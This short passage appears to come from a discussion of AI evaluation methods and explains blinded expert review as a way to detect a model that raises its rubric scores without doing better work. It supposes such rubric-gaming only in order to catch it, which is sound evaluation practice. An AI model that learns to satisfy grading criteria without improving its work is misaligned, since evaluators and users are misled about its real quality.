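The blinded expert review is another check, because its verdicts don't depend on the written criteria. If a new model scores much higher on the rubric but the experts accept no more of its work and need as long as before to finish it, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rubric without doing better work. This check works only if the experts judge the work as they would in their own projects, without seeing the rubric, and if developers don't also train models on the experts' verdicts.
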